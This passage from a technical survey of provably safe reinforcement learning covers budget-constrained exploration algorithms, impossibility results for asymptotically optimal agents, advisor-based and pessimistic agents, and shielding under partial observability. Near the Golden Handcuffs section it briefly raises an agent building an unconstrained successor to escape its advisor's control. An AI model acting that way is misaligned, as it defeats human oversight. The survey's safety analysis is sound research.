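Even after that, the best policy within budget may fail the test because the agent still overestimates its cost. The proof therefore uses a mixture that follows the best policy in some episodes and the baseline in the rest. Suppose the pessimistic costs are 0.055 for the best policy and 0.005 for the baseline. With a budget of 0.01, the mixture can use the best policy in 10% of episodes. The bonus for rarely tried pairs has to be large enough to make this mixture look at least as rewarding as the best policy really is. If the gap between the baseline's cost and the budget is smaller, the mixture can use the best policy less often, so the bonus has to be larger, which makes the agent's reward predictions less accurate.

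The theorem measures the loss as regret, the total difference in expected reward between the best policy within budget and the policies the agent actually followed. With probability at least 1 − δ, OptPess-LP never follows a policy that exceeds the budget, and its regret over K episodes is at most about

H³/(d − d₀) · √(|S|³|A|K),

plus a term that doesn't grow with K apart from logarithms. Because regret grows with √K, the average loss per episode halves whenever the number of episodes quadruples.

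Liu and colleagues also show that the agent need not know d₀ exactly. If it knows no safe policy, only that one with cost d₀ exists, their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, still achieves regret of the same order. This algorithm may exceed the budget in early episodes, but its total excess, in which episodes under the budget offset those over it, stays below a fixed number however long it runs.

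### DOPE: less time on the baseline

When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, they found that it kept returning to its baseline for very long stretches. They attribute this to its pessimism about costs, which discourages exploration more than the reward bonus encourages it. Their algorithm, DOPE, adds a second source of optimism by choosing a policy together with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data. The cost estimate uses the same probabilities, but DOPE adds a penalty large enough to cover their difference from the true ones, so the policy remains within budget.

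DOPE's regret is at most about

H³|S|/(d − d₀) · √(|A|K),

which is smaller than the bound for OptPess-LP by a factor of √|S|. Its baseline phase still grows with 1/(d − d₀)².

Bura and colleagues tested the algorithms with a baseline policy that was optimal for a fifth of the real budget. In one task, the agent streamed media to a device and had to keep the playback buffer from running empty. It could use a fast connection in at most half of the ten steps on average. Over 20 runs, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP exceeded the budget, while an optimistic algorithm without pessimism about costs exceeded it by a wide margin. DOPE's regret began to level off, while OptPess-LP's kept growing at a constant rate. Less cautious baselines reduced DOPE's regret slightly.

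### ActSafe: from states to policies

A robot can't keep a separate count for each state, because its position and speed vary continuously. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) is designed for this setting. It learns a function f that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The real next state also includes random Gaussian noise. The theorem assumes that f and the cost function are Lipschitz continuous and that f has a bounded norm in a known function space, the kind of bound that Fiedler and colleagues consider hard to justify for SafeOpt. The agent also starts with a set of policies known to be within budget.

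The way this set grows resembles the safety test in CoLSAFE-MDP, with policies in place of places. Let P(π′) be the highest expected cost that a known safe policy π′ could have under any model that fits the data. The agent may add a new policy π if

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D limits how much the expected cost can change when the agent switches from π′ to π. More data lower P(π′) and so make room for policies further away.

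ActSafe works in two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores reward and follows whichever safe policy would take it through the situations where its model is most uncertain. It then searches the policies it has certified as safe for the one with the highest reward. As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode is within budget and the second-stage policy is nearly the best that can be reached with a given number of expansions of the certified set. The number of episodes required in the first stage grows with the sixth power of the episode length.

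On two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the average model, without pessimism, was unsafe. For robots that learned from camera images, As and colleagues replaced the statistical model with an ensemble of neural networks. Untrained networks cannot predict danger, so the robot first collected data for 200,000 steps without being penalised for unsafe behaviour. The guarantee of safety from the first episode does not cover this warm-up. After it, ActSafe exceeded its limits far less than the other methods did and earned slightly less reward than the best of them.

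### SOOPER: explore until it is time to fall back

ActSafe may collect almost no reward during its first stage. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, SOOPER, that pursues reward from the start. It begins with a single cautious policy, called the prior, which engineers can train in a simulator or on recorded data. The theory again assumes Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants and a known bound on the norm of f. The prior must be within budget under every model the agent initially considers possible. From every state, its expected cost must also be no higher than the best policy's.

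The last condition is needed only for performance. If it fails, SOOPER still stays within the cost budget, but it may converge to a policy that is the best only among those that always leave enough of the budget to switch to the prior policy.

During an episode, the agent checks each action its exploring policy suggests. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the prior. (SOOPER discounts later costs.) If the sum is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the prior, and the proof assumes it follows the prior until the episode ends. Suppose the budget d is 10 and the agent has used 7. If the suggested action followed by the prior could cost another 4, while the prior alone would cost at most 2.5, the agent switches because the first option could bring the total to 11.

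The safety proof is an induction over the steps of the episode. At the start, following the prior alone keeps the expected total cost below d. An exploring action passes the test only if falling back to the prior afterwards would still keep it below d. The agent's expected total cost therefore stays below d whether or not it ever falls back. As with ASE's intervals, one failure probability δ covers the chance that the agent's models are wrong.

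SOOPER limits the average cost across outcomes and, unlike ASE, does not check each outcome separately. If the budget were slightly above 0.01, the hop with a 1% risk of a fatal fall could therefore pass SOOPER's test. After a fall, the cost so far would jump to 1 and the agent would switch to the prior, which would no longer help.

To find a better exploring policy, the agent trains in its own learned model. A simulated episode ends when the safety test fails, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior would have earned from there. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain. These rules encourage the agent to find ways to earn more reward than the prior without triggering the switch. They also turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one that standard algorithms can solve.

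Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode is within budget and the regret over N episodes is at most of order

Γ^(7/2) · √N,

where Γ is the most information that the data from about N log N steps could provide about f. The average loss per episode goes to zero if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7), which is a demanding condition on how smooth the world is. Unlike ActSafe's theorem, this one limits the reward lost throughout learning.

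### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

Wendl and colleagues trained priors in simulators and then let SOOPER continue training in five simulated tasks with different physics. It stayed within budget in all five, and in each task no other method that stayed within budget earned more reward. They estimated costs in these tests by averaging over batches of 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget. SOOPER also stayed within budget when random disturbances shifted each action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the theorem does not cover such noise.

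The prior also sped up learning. In one test, the researchers halved the radius of the target that a simulated robot had to reach. Starting from a policy trained on the larger target, SOOPER learned the new task quickly. Versions that had to learn their exploring policy from scratch failed to do so within 200 episodes. When a simple braking manoeuvre replaced the prior as the fallback, the robot stayed within budget but learned more slowly.

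The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres to a goal, choosing an action 60 times a second. The cost of hitting a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch added little cost. Over five training runs, the car's average cost never exceeded the limit, and its final reward was roughly twice that of the prior. In another experiment, the researchers trained the prior on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, and SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the limit.

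These programs estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks. The theorem assumes that these estimates are reliable, but the experiments can only suggest that they were good enough in these tasks.

### A thousand episodes within budget

In the two-rope world with a 1% risk per hop, an agent that has finished learning can earn about 15.7 in a 20-step episode by walking from home to the goal platform. Hopping along the high rope is faster and earns about 17.4, even allowing for the falls. Hopping causes just under 0.01 falls per episode, which is within the budget, so the best permitted policy hops every time.

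The agent survives each episode with probability 0.99, so it survives a thousand episodes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A fatal fall is therefore 99.996% likely, yet the agent has zero constraint violations by the standard of OptPess-LP's theorem. The δ in that theorem is the chance that the agent misjudges a policy's expected cost. It doesn't measure how often the agent falls while following a policy it judged correctly.

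A smaller budget reduces the risk but delays learning.

| Budget per episode | Episodes with a hop | Chance of a fatal fall in 1,000 episodes | Baseline phase, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | All | 99.996% | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 63% | 100 |
| 0.00005 | 1 in 200 | 4.9% | 40,000 |

To keep the risk over all K episodes below 5%, one could set the budget to 0.05/K. The regret bound would then grow with K√K, although even an agent that received no reward would have a regret of at most HK. The limit on the length of the baseline phase would grow with K², so the theorem would no longer guarantee that the agent ever stops using the baseline policy.

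One alternative is to limit the average cost of the worst cases, a measure called conditional value at risk. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue for it because ordinary constrained learning treats rare catastrophes no differently from frequent small costs. In their example maze, an agent that considers only averages takes a short path because its average cost is lower than a long path's, despite a small chance of a cost far above the limit.

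On the ropes, a limit of 0.01 on the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes would permit a fall in at most 0.05% of all episodes. That is 20 times stricter than the same limit on the overall average, but the chance of at least one fatal fall in a thousand episodes could still be 39%. McCarthy and colleagues' method also has no proof of safety during training.

### When the weaker guarantee is the better choice

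In many systems, the cost adds up over time, and its average is what matters. Bura and colleagues mention the average power that a wireless device radiates and how often a self-driving car brakes, which affects passengers' comfort. An agent that rejected every action that might cause a hard brake could barely drive.

Expected-cost methods also work where nobody can supply the analogies that ASE needs, because the budget pays for direct trials.

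The stricter standard may be impossible to meet in continuous worlds. Under the Gaussian noise that ActSafe and SOOPER assume, every action has some chance of putting the robot in any region of the state space, including a harmful one. There is therefore no minimum transition probability, and generally no closed set that contains only harmless pairs. The expected cost is still well defined, and the robot can keep it low.

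All these methods assume that another episode can follow a costly one. This is reasonable for the race car, which someone can put back at the start after it hits a tyre. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single run without resets and keeping the robot out of particular states with high probability as open problems for SOOPER. Both would have to be solved for a task like Petit's high-wire walk, where a fall could be fatal.

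## Asking an advisor when safety cannot be shown

An agent in a wholly unfamiliar world may have no safe place to start, no analogies and no baseline policy known to be within budget. It may still be able to ask someone who knows the world better.

### Why an agent that must try everything destroys itself

The case for asking an advisor rests partly on an impossibility result from Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider worlds that are never reset and where what happens next may depend on the whole history. The only restriction is that a computer program could calculate the probabilities. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled to the same range, so an agent that receives the highest reward forever has a value of 1.

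An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such world, with probability 1,

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as the history h grows.

V*(h) is the best value any policy could achieve after that history, and V^π(h) is the value of the agent's own policy π. This standard is as lenient about traps as Strehl and Littman's count of mistakes, because both measure the agent's performance only from its current situation.

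Even so, meeting the standard is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an agent that meets it, any event, such as the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. The proof needs one assumption about the true world, called No Heaven, which says that the agent's value does not approach 1. This means that nothing the agent does leads to near-maximal reward forever, though maximal rewards may still occur now and then.

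E stays accessible if there is a situation that recurs forever and a fixed policy that, when followed for k steps from that situation, causes E with probability at least ε, where k and ε > 0 are also fixed. A program must be able to recognise the situation and compute the policy. If no such situation and policy exist, E has become inaccessible.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent tries some way of acting ten times in a recurring situation and then never again.

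1. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the eleventh try, after which every reward is 1 forever. A program can compute this world too, so the agent has to become optimal in it.
2. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both and never makes the eleventh try.
3. In the imagined world, an eleventh try would be worth 1 each time the situation recurs. The agent's value stays below 1 by a fixed margin, because it collects only the rewards of the real world, where No Heaven holds.
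4. The gap therefore never closes, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal.

The same argument works for any number in place of ten, so the agent must try everything infinitely often. If each try causes E with probability at least ε, the chance that E has not happened after n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

Suppose the goal platform in the two-rope world gave a reward of 0.9 per step. An agent on the platform could not rule out that stepping back and hopping once more would bring a reward of 1 forever. Each attempt has a 21% risk (0.7 × 0.3) of a fatal fall, so the chance of surviving 20 attempts is below 1%. If the platform gave a reward of 1, the No Heaven assumption would fail and the agent could in principle stay put, but Cohen and colleagues note that the asymptotically optimal agents they review keep trying everything even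 then.

They call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible. They reason that a capable agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, always has some way to destroy itself, so an agent that has lost every such way has lost most of its abilities. This interpretation is not part of the theorem. Destruction might also have become inaccessible because someone added a safeguard, which could leave the agent's abilities intact.

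Relaxing the standard so that only the average gap must go to zero helps little, because E still either happens or becomes inaccessible from every situation that takes up a lasting share of the agent's time.

The theorem does not apply to ASE because ASE has to succeed in far fewer environments. It assumes that transition probabilities never change and that the rewards are known, so repeating an action an eleventh time cannot lead to a large reward that the first ten times gave no hint of.

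Another option is to give up on optimality. An agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs may decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth at least 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the date never comes rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring for good. Whether such an agent stops exploring before it meets a trap depends on its initial beliefs.

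### Leaving exploration to an advisor

An advisor (a "mentor" in most of the papers) is a person or policy that can choose an action when the agent asks. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. It holds beliefs about the world and about the advisor's policy, and it is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more by watching the advisor.

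The probability that Mentee hands over to the advisor provably goes to zero, and Mentee's value eventually at least matches the advisor's. The probability goes to zero because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn, whereas asking at a steady rate forever would give it an infinite amount of information.

In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The advisor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee got a higher average reward than the advisor did. It also outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked the advisor for help on about 7% of steps.

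Mentee's exploration is as safe as its advisor, but the proof does not guarantee its safety when it acts alone. It may generalise badly from what it has seen and enter a trap while trying to collect reward.

### When to act alone and when to delegate

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a rule that protects the agent by limiting when it can act without the advisor. The world is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a known reward function. The agent has N hypotheses, one of which is true, and each describes where actions lead and how the advisor behaves. At every step, the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor. When it delegates, it sees the advisor's action and the result.

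The advisor must be "sane", which means two things in every state:

- It never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
- It takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some ε > 0.

A sane advisor can still be mediocre. If every action were harmless, an advisor that chose at random would qualify. In the two-rope example, a sane advisor may dawdle and fall onto the mat, but it must never hop while on the high rope. It must also sometimes hop from home up to the high rope, so an advisor that always stayed at home would not qualify.

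Defining harm by "long-term value" sets a different standard from ASE's. A trap here is a state that reduces the agent's attainable reward by a fraction that does not shrink as its horizon lengthens. A single accident that loses 100 units of reward is not a trap, because the loss hardly matters over a million steps, but ASE would forbid it.

The algorithm works in intervals of T steps:

1. At the start of an interval, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for it.
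2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers. If the advisor might take that action under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after each step and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.
4. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, it takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegates when there is none.

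The check works because a sane advisor never enters a trap. If the true hypothesis is still on the list, any action that passes the check is one the real advisor might take, so it is not a trap. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the agent wants to go left, but under one hypothesis the advisor never would. The agent cannot safely rule out that hypothesis from its own experience, so it delegates once, sees the advisor go left, and removes the hypothesis from the list.

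The number of questions is limited because each one is informative. When the agent delegates because its preferred action failed the check, it gives probability at least η to a hypothesis under which the advisor often takes that action, and at least η to one under which the advisor never does. Watching the advisor helps to tell them apart. Kosoy shows that every delegation yields at least

η · ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1))

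units of information on average, while the agent's uncertainty at the start is only ln N. With ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this allows about 6,060 delegations on average. But the agent may also discard the true hypothesis by bad luck, with a probability of up to η(N − 1), or 9%. Cutting η to 0.001 reduces that risk to 0.9% and raises the number of delegations to about 60,600.

Kosoy's main result concerns regret, here the difference between the best possible value and the agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1. If η and T suit the discount factor γ, the regret is at most a constant times

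Ξ · (1 − γ)^(1/4), with Ξ = [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1)]^(1/4),

where |A| is the number of actions and t measures how costly a non-fatal mistake can be. The number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). An agent whose horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 10,000 times longer therefore asks about ten times as often and has a tenth of the regret.

The bound is useful only over very long horizons. With ten hypotheses, three actions, ε = 0.1, t = 0 and the constant set to one, a regret of 1% requires a horizon of about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps. The agent would then, with at least 98% probability, delegate at most 300 million times, or about once per ten million steps. The agent must also know its horizon in advance, because η and T depend on it.

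### An advisor who sometimes errs

Kosoy's sanity condition allows no fatal mistakes, but real advisors make mistakes. If an advisor has a 0.1% chance of taking a fatal action in some state, it may take that action when asked. The agent's check will also allow the action, because it tests only whether the advisor might take it.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) refers to an earlier theorem that instead required the advisor to favour the best action. The advisor could still make errors, but its probability of taking an action that would lose a share x of the attainable value had to be at most e^(−bx), where b measures how rational the advisor is.

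One objection is that such an advisor takes every action with some probability, including one that leads into a trap. If the agent keeps asking, either the agent or the advisor will eventually enter it.

The theorem covers a series of agents with longer and longer horizons, each with a more careful advisor, rather than one advisor working forever. In this series, b must grow faster than the two-thirds power of the horizon. Even at exactly that rate, b would be 100 for a horizon of 1,000 steps. The advisor would then take an action that loses a tenth of the value at most once in 22,000 times, so the risk from delegating all 1,000 steps would be under 5%. For a horizon of a million steps, b would be 10,000 and the risk would be negligible. The chance of ending up in a trap therefore goes to zero as the horizon grows.

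This is a fair answer to the mathematical point, but the objection still holds for a single agent whose advisor has a fixed error rate. The only remedy in that case is for the agent to stop asking before the errors accumulate.

Kosoy concedes that the requirement remains unrealistic for humans. It also assumes an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe, which rules out one of the most important uses of such a system: preventing catastrophes that people cannot. The 2017 version allows for "corrupt" states, in which the advisor and the reward signal become unreliable. But the advisor must never lead the agent into one, and there must always be a nearly optimal action that avoids them.

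Kosoy's result seems to cover worlds with traps, although Michael Cohen suggested otherwise in a comment on the post. He cited a step in the proof that assumes every state can be reached from the start, but that step only removes states the agent could never visit. It does not remove a fatal fall, because the agent can reach one from the start, even though it cannot return.

Requiring a finite list of hypotheses is itself a severe restriction. Plaut and colleagues, who posed "Heaven or Hell", avoid it by assuming that the agent can transfer what it learns from the advisor between similar states, much as ASE does with analogies. Under standard assumptions from online learning theory, they prove that both the agent's regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when some mistakes are irreversible.

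### Treating the unprecedented as fatal

If no situation ever recurs exactly, the agent cannot look up what the advisor did last time. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) instead makes the agent pessimistic about anything new. The agent holds beliefs over a countable set of world-models that includes the true one, and the models may depend on the whole history. It keeps just enough of the most probable models to cover a share β of its belief, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them.

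To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the advisor from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the advisor would earn in that world-model. It defers to the advisor if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. For example, if the advisor would earn 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.6, and the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.15.

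In the earlier impossibility argument, the agent had to take seriously a model identical to the real world except that some untried action leads to paradise. The safety proof uses the same idea, but with an action that leads to ruin. For any event E, consider a model that matches the real world until E happens and gives zero reward forever after.

1. As long as E has not happened, the data fit the twin exactly as well as the truth. The ratio of their probabilities therefore stays at its starting value, c.
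2. The probability of the true model is unlikely ever to fall far. If it starts at w, the chance that it ever drops to w/k or below is at most 1/k.
3. If β is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the models the agent considers. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero.
4. The agent therefore chooses some other action, or defers if every action has a worst-case value of zero.

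It follows that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

the agent is never the first to cause E. Either the advisor causes it or it never happens. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even to know what it is. The event only has to be simple enough to compute that the twin belongs to the agent's set of models.

This guarantee requires extreme caution. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, β must be 0.9999999 for a 99% guarantee. The designers also have to choose β without knowing c for a catastrophe they have not imagined. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of supervised operation beforehand would raise the probability of the true model and so ease the requirement on w.

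The agent's value also provably ends up at least matching the advisor's, and the probability of asking goes to zero. The proof requires all real rewards to exceed some positive number, so that zero reward is a threat that never actually occurs. Neither result gives a bound on how long this takes.

A pessimistic agent can do better than its advisor. If the advisor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time, whatever the value of β. The advisor has taken both actions before, so the agent has no reason to avoid either.

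However, the guarantee covers only the first occurrence of E. Once the advisor has caused E and the rewards have continued, the data are inconsistent with the twin, and the theorem does not rule out the agent causing E after that.

### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) reaches a similar guarantee with a simpler design that changes only the range of rewards the agent considers possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is also possible, where L is large. An agent used to high rewards therefore has little to gain from trying something new and, as far as it knows, much to lose.

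The agent normally maximises expected reward under a universal prior, which gives some probability to every world a program could simulate and more to those with short programs. Whenever the best value it can foresee falls to −1 or below, an advisor chooses the next action. If the agent thinks there is a probability p that every reward will be −L from now on, its value is at most

1 − (L + 1)p,

which is −1 when p = 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,000, a suspicion of 0.2% is enough to trigger the override.

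The agent is more suspicious when a short program can single out the present moment. "Stop the first time the agent steps on to the high rope" is a short instruction. The agent considers some worlds that follow such an instruction and then turn into hell, and these worlds have noticeable probability because the instruction is short. A routine moment, such as the 48,211th step along the low rope, takes longer to specify, so it arouses less suspicion.

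Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if a program of K bits can recognise E, and L is at least 2^(K+C) for some constant C, the agent never causes E before an advisor has done so. Unlike the pessimistic agent's guarantee, this one has no failure probability, and the required L does not depend on the probability the agent assigned to the true world. A larger L can also keep the agent from causing E after an advisor has caused it once by mistake. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, E must have happened at least 36 times before the agent may cause it.

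The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen advisor from time to time in order to learn. The chance of starting such a spell is t^(−1/3) at step t, or 1% at step one million, and the spells slowly lengthen. Over the first T steps, they take up at most

T^(2/3) · ln T / (4(1 − γ))

steps on average. With γ = 0.9, that is 35% of the first million steps, 5% of the first billion and 0.7% of the first trillion. Safety overrides are limited in total, however long the agent runs. If L = 1,000 and the true world had a prior probability of one in a million, there are at most about 138,000 on average.

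In return, the agent does about as well as its best advisor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. Cohen and Hutter had shown only that their agent eventually reaches this level of performance.

Increasing L makes the agent safer, but the bound on lost reward grows with L². Each additional bit in the description of E doubles the penalty needed, so a catastrophe that takes a long program to recognise may still happen. The agent also avoids good novelties because it cannot tell them from bad ones. It will not do something no advisor has ever done, even if that is the only way to a much better result. Nobody can run the agent as defined, because computing its beliefs exactly is impossible.

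### What the advisor has to be capable of

| Agent | World | Advisor | Protection when acting alone | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Any computable world | Follows a policy the agent considers possible | None | Probability goes to zero |
| Kosoy's delegative agent | Finite, from a finite list | Never enters a trap; sometimes acts optimally | Avoids traps with high probability | Grow like (1 − γ)^(−1/4) |
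| Pessimistic agent | Any world in a countable set | Follows a policy the agent considers possible | Probably never the first to cause E | Probability goes to zero |
| Golden Handcuffs | Any computable world with rewards from 0 to 1 | Any | Never the first to cause E, if E is simple enough | At most about T^(2/3) · ln T in T steps |

The theorems for the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs hold with any advisor, but the guarantee that the agent is never the first to do something dangerous gives no protection if the advisor is reckless.

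None of these advisors has to recognise danger. In other methods, a person watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is better where the person can spot every dangerous action, because it interferes less, but they doubt that people can do so in complex worlds. A person may never carry out an elaborate, disastrous sequence of steps because it would not occur to them, and still fail to recognise the danger when a machine begins it.

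The advisor must also cope with situations the agent has created, which is harder. Kosoy's condition applies to every state, including those the advisor would never have entered. A pilot who flies safely from take-off to landing may not be safe when handed the controls in a spin. Ebtekar and Cohen list this among their open problems, since each advisor inherits the situation left by the agent and the other advisors. They also suggest that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. An advisor could then take control of the original agent and still be unable to stop its successor.

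## When the world breaks the theorem's premises

Every guarantee so far applies only to worlds that fit the model behind it. Roderick and colleagues state five assumptions explicitly, so an engineer can question each one. The model itself also assumes that the harm labels are correct, the agent can see which state it is in, transition probabilities never change, there are finitely many states, and nothing in the world can alter the agent. ASE never tests these further assumptions. If one of them is false, the permitted failure probability δ does not account for the consequences.

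### Harm labels that are wrong

ASE uses the reward function to identify harmful state-action pairs. Its certification algorithm accepts a pair as a candidate only if R(s, a) ≥ 0, and the proof of Lemma 3 relies on this condition to show that every certified pair is harmless. If an engineer forgets to give a harmful pair a negative reward, the agent certifies it under the same conditions as a harmless one.

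The return test catches some of these mistakes. If the engineer gave every action after a fatal fall a reward of 0, the agent would still not hop on the high rope, because it cannot get home after such a fall. The more dangerous labelling mistakes involve harm that doesn't stop the agent from getting home. In the earlier practice run, the agent hopped on the low rope about 125 times. If someone had stored fragile equipment on the mat below, the agent would have landed on it nearly 40 times.

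ASE would not detect a harmful state-action pair labelled as harmless, because it records only the next state after each action and never compares the rewards it was given with what happens. Theorem 1 would remain true as written, since R(s, a) is never negative, but R would no longer measure harm. The opposite mistake, labelling a harmless pair as harmful, can only reduce the agent's reward.

Some methods learn the labels. CoLSAFE-MDP learns them from noisy numerical measurements, but people can often say only whether an action is safe. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, which learns from such yes-or-no answers. Between episodes, the agent can ask a person about any action in any state it has seen, including actions it has not tried. It keeps every safety rule that fits the answers so far and follows only policies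 that are safe under all of those rules.

Suppose a cleaning robot may drive forward only above some minimum distance from a staircase, but does not know that distance. A person has labelled driving forward as safe at 100 cm and unsafe at 20 cm. The minimum could be anywhere in between, so the robot does not drive forward in that zone. Instead, it looks for a safe way into the zone, such as driving sideways, and later asks about the states it saw there.

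Bennett and colleagues prove that SABRE never takes an unsafe action during training. This holds with certainty because the agent never relies on a statistical estimate to judge safety. With high probability, the final policy is also nearly the best safe one. These results hold even with infinitely many states, but they require that the answers the agent gets about safety are always right, that it starts with a policy known to be safe, and that the true safety rule is among the candidates it considers.

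If an electrical cord lies 150 cm from the staircase, the last condition fails, because no rule based on a single distance limit can describe both dangers. The robot will roll over the cord without querying whether that spot is safe, because SABRE queries only where the remaining rules disagree, and here they all classify driving forward as safe.

SABRE also doesn't handle delayed danger well. It accepts a new policy only if the policy would take a safe action in every state, including states it would never visit. No new policy can meet this condition if the world contains a state where every action is harmful, such as the moment after a tightrope walker loses balance.

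In problems with a cost limit, the limit may be unknown. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) estimates it from data and can use a pessimistic estimate. The theorem bounds the total violation, which is weaker than ruling out harm.

### Situations that look the same

ASE assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of switching on a light, which is safe unless there is a gas leak. An agent that cannot smell gas would treat a dark room with a leak and a dark room without one as the same state. If it practised only in rooms without a leak, it would conclude from Lemma 2 that the switch only turns on the light, and would then certify the switch as safe in both kinds of room.

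The proof fails at the bound behind the confidence intervals, which requires every try of a pair to come from the same distribution. If each try had an independent 1% chance of coinciding with a leak, the bound would still hold. An explosion would be an ordinary random outcome, and an agent that knew τ could allow for it. But when leaks last, all the agent's tries may come from rooms without a leak. The agent then learns nothing about a room with one, however many tries it makes, and the first sign of its mistake is the explosion.

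Carr and colleagues solve this by tracking every state the agent might be in. Let B be the current set of possible states. After each action, the new set contains every state that could follow from some state in B and could produce what the agent now observes. A program called a shield blocks any action that could lead to a set from which the agent might be unable to stay safe. In the example, B first contains both "leak" and "no leak", so the shield blocks the switch. If a gas detector that never misses a leak stays silent, only "no leak" remains and the shield allows the switch.

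This is the closed-set argument again, with sets of states in place of single states. Unlike an ASE agent, though, this agent does not learn which outcomes are possible. Someone has to list every possible transition in advance, though not its probability. If the agent only has to avoid harm, the list may include transitions that cannot happen, but it must not leave out any that can. (One sentence in the paper states this condition the wrong way round, but the formal definition is correct.)

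The number of sets also grows quickly with the number of states. Nine states have 511 non-empty sets, and 100 states have about 10³⁰. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore divides the world into parts, computes a shield for each, and passes information between them when the agent crosses a border. This works in environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle, but it still needs the list of transitions.

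In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that transition probabilities are known in Markov decision processes, where the agent sees its state. They learn a range of transition probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence, and build a shield for the worst case in that range. They guarantee that the agent meets its safety requirement with at least a chosen probability.

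An agent that sees only part of its state can also learn where its actions lead if it accepts a limit on expected cost. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, treat the agent's last l actions and l + 1 observations as if they were its state. This changes the expected discounted cost of any policy based on these windows by at most

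2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²,

so the agent can stay within the true limit by aiming for one that is lower by this amount. The number κ comes from an assumption called filter stability: whenever two agents with different beliefs about the hidden state take the same action and see the same result, the distance between their beliefs shrinks by at least a fraction κ.

With γ = 0.95 and κ = 0.5, remembering 17 actions brings the error below 0.01. But Zaccaria and colleagues' test grid has five possible observations and four actions, which gives about 6.6 × 10²² windows of that length.

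The filter stability assumption also excludes the case of the lasting gas leak. Suppose one agent smelled gas an hour ago and another did not, and both have since seen nothing informative. Their beliefs about a leak are as far apart as before, so filter stability fails. The theorem therefore helps least with dangers that stay hidden for a long time. It also requires a policy that stays strictly below the cost limit and a reliable way to estimate policies' values. Zaccaria and colleagues note that their bounds hold on average over the policies tried during learning, so individual policies may exceed the limit.

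None of these results covers an agent that sees only part of its state, has to learn what its actions can do, and must never cause harm.

### A world that changes

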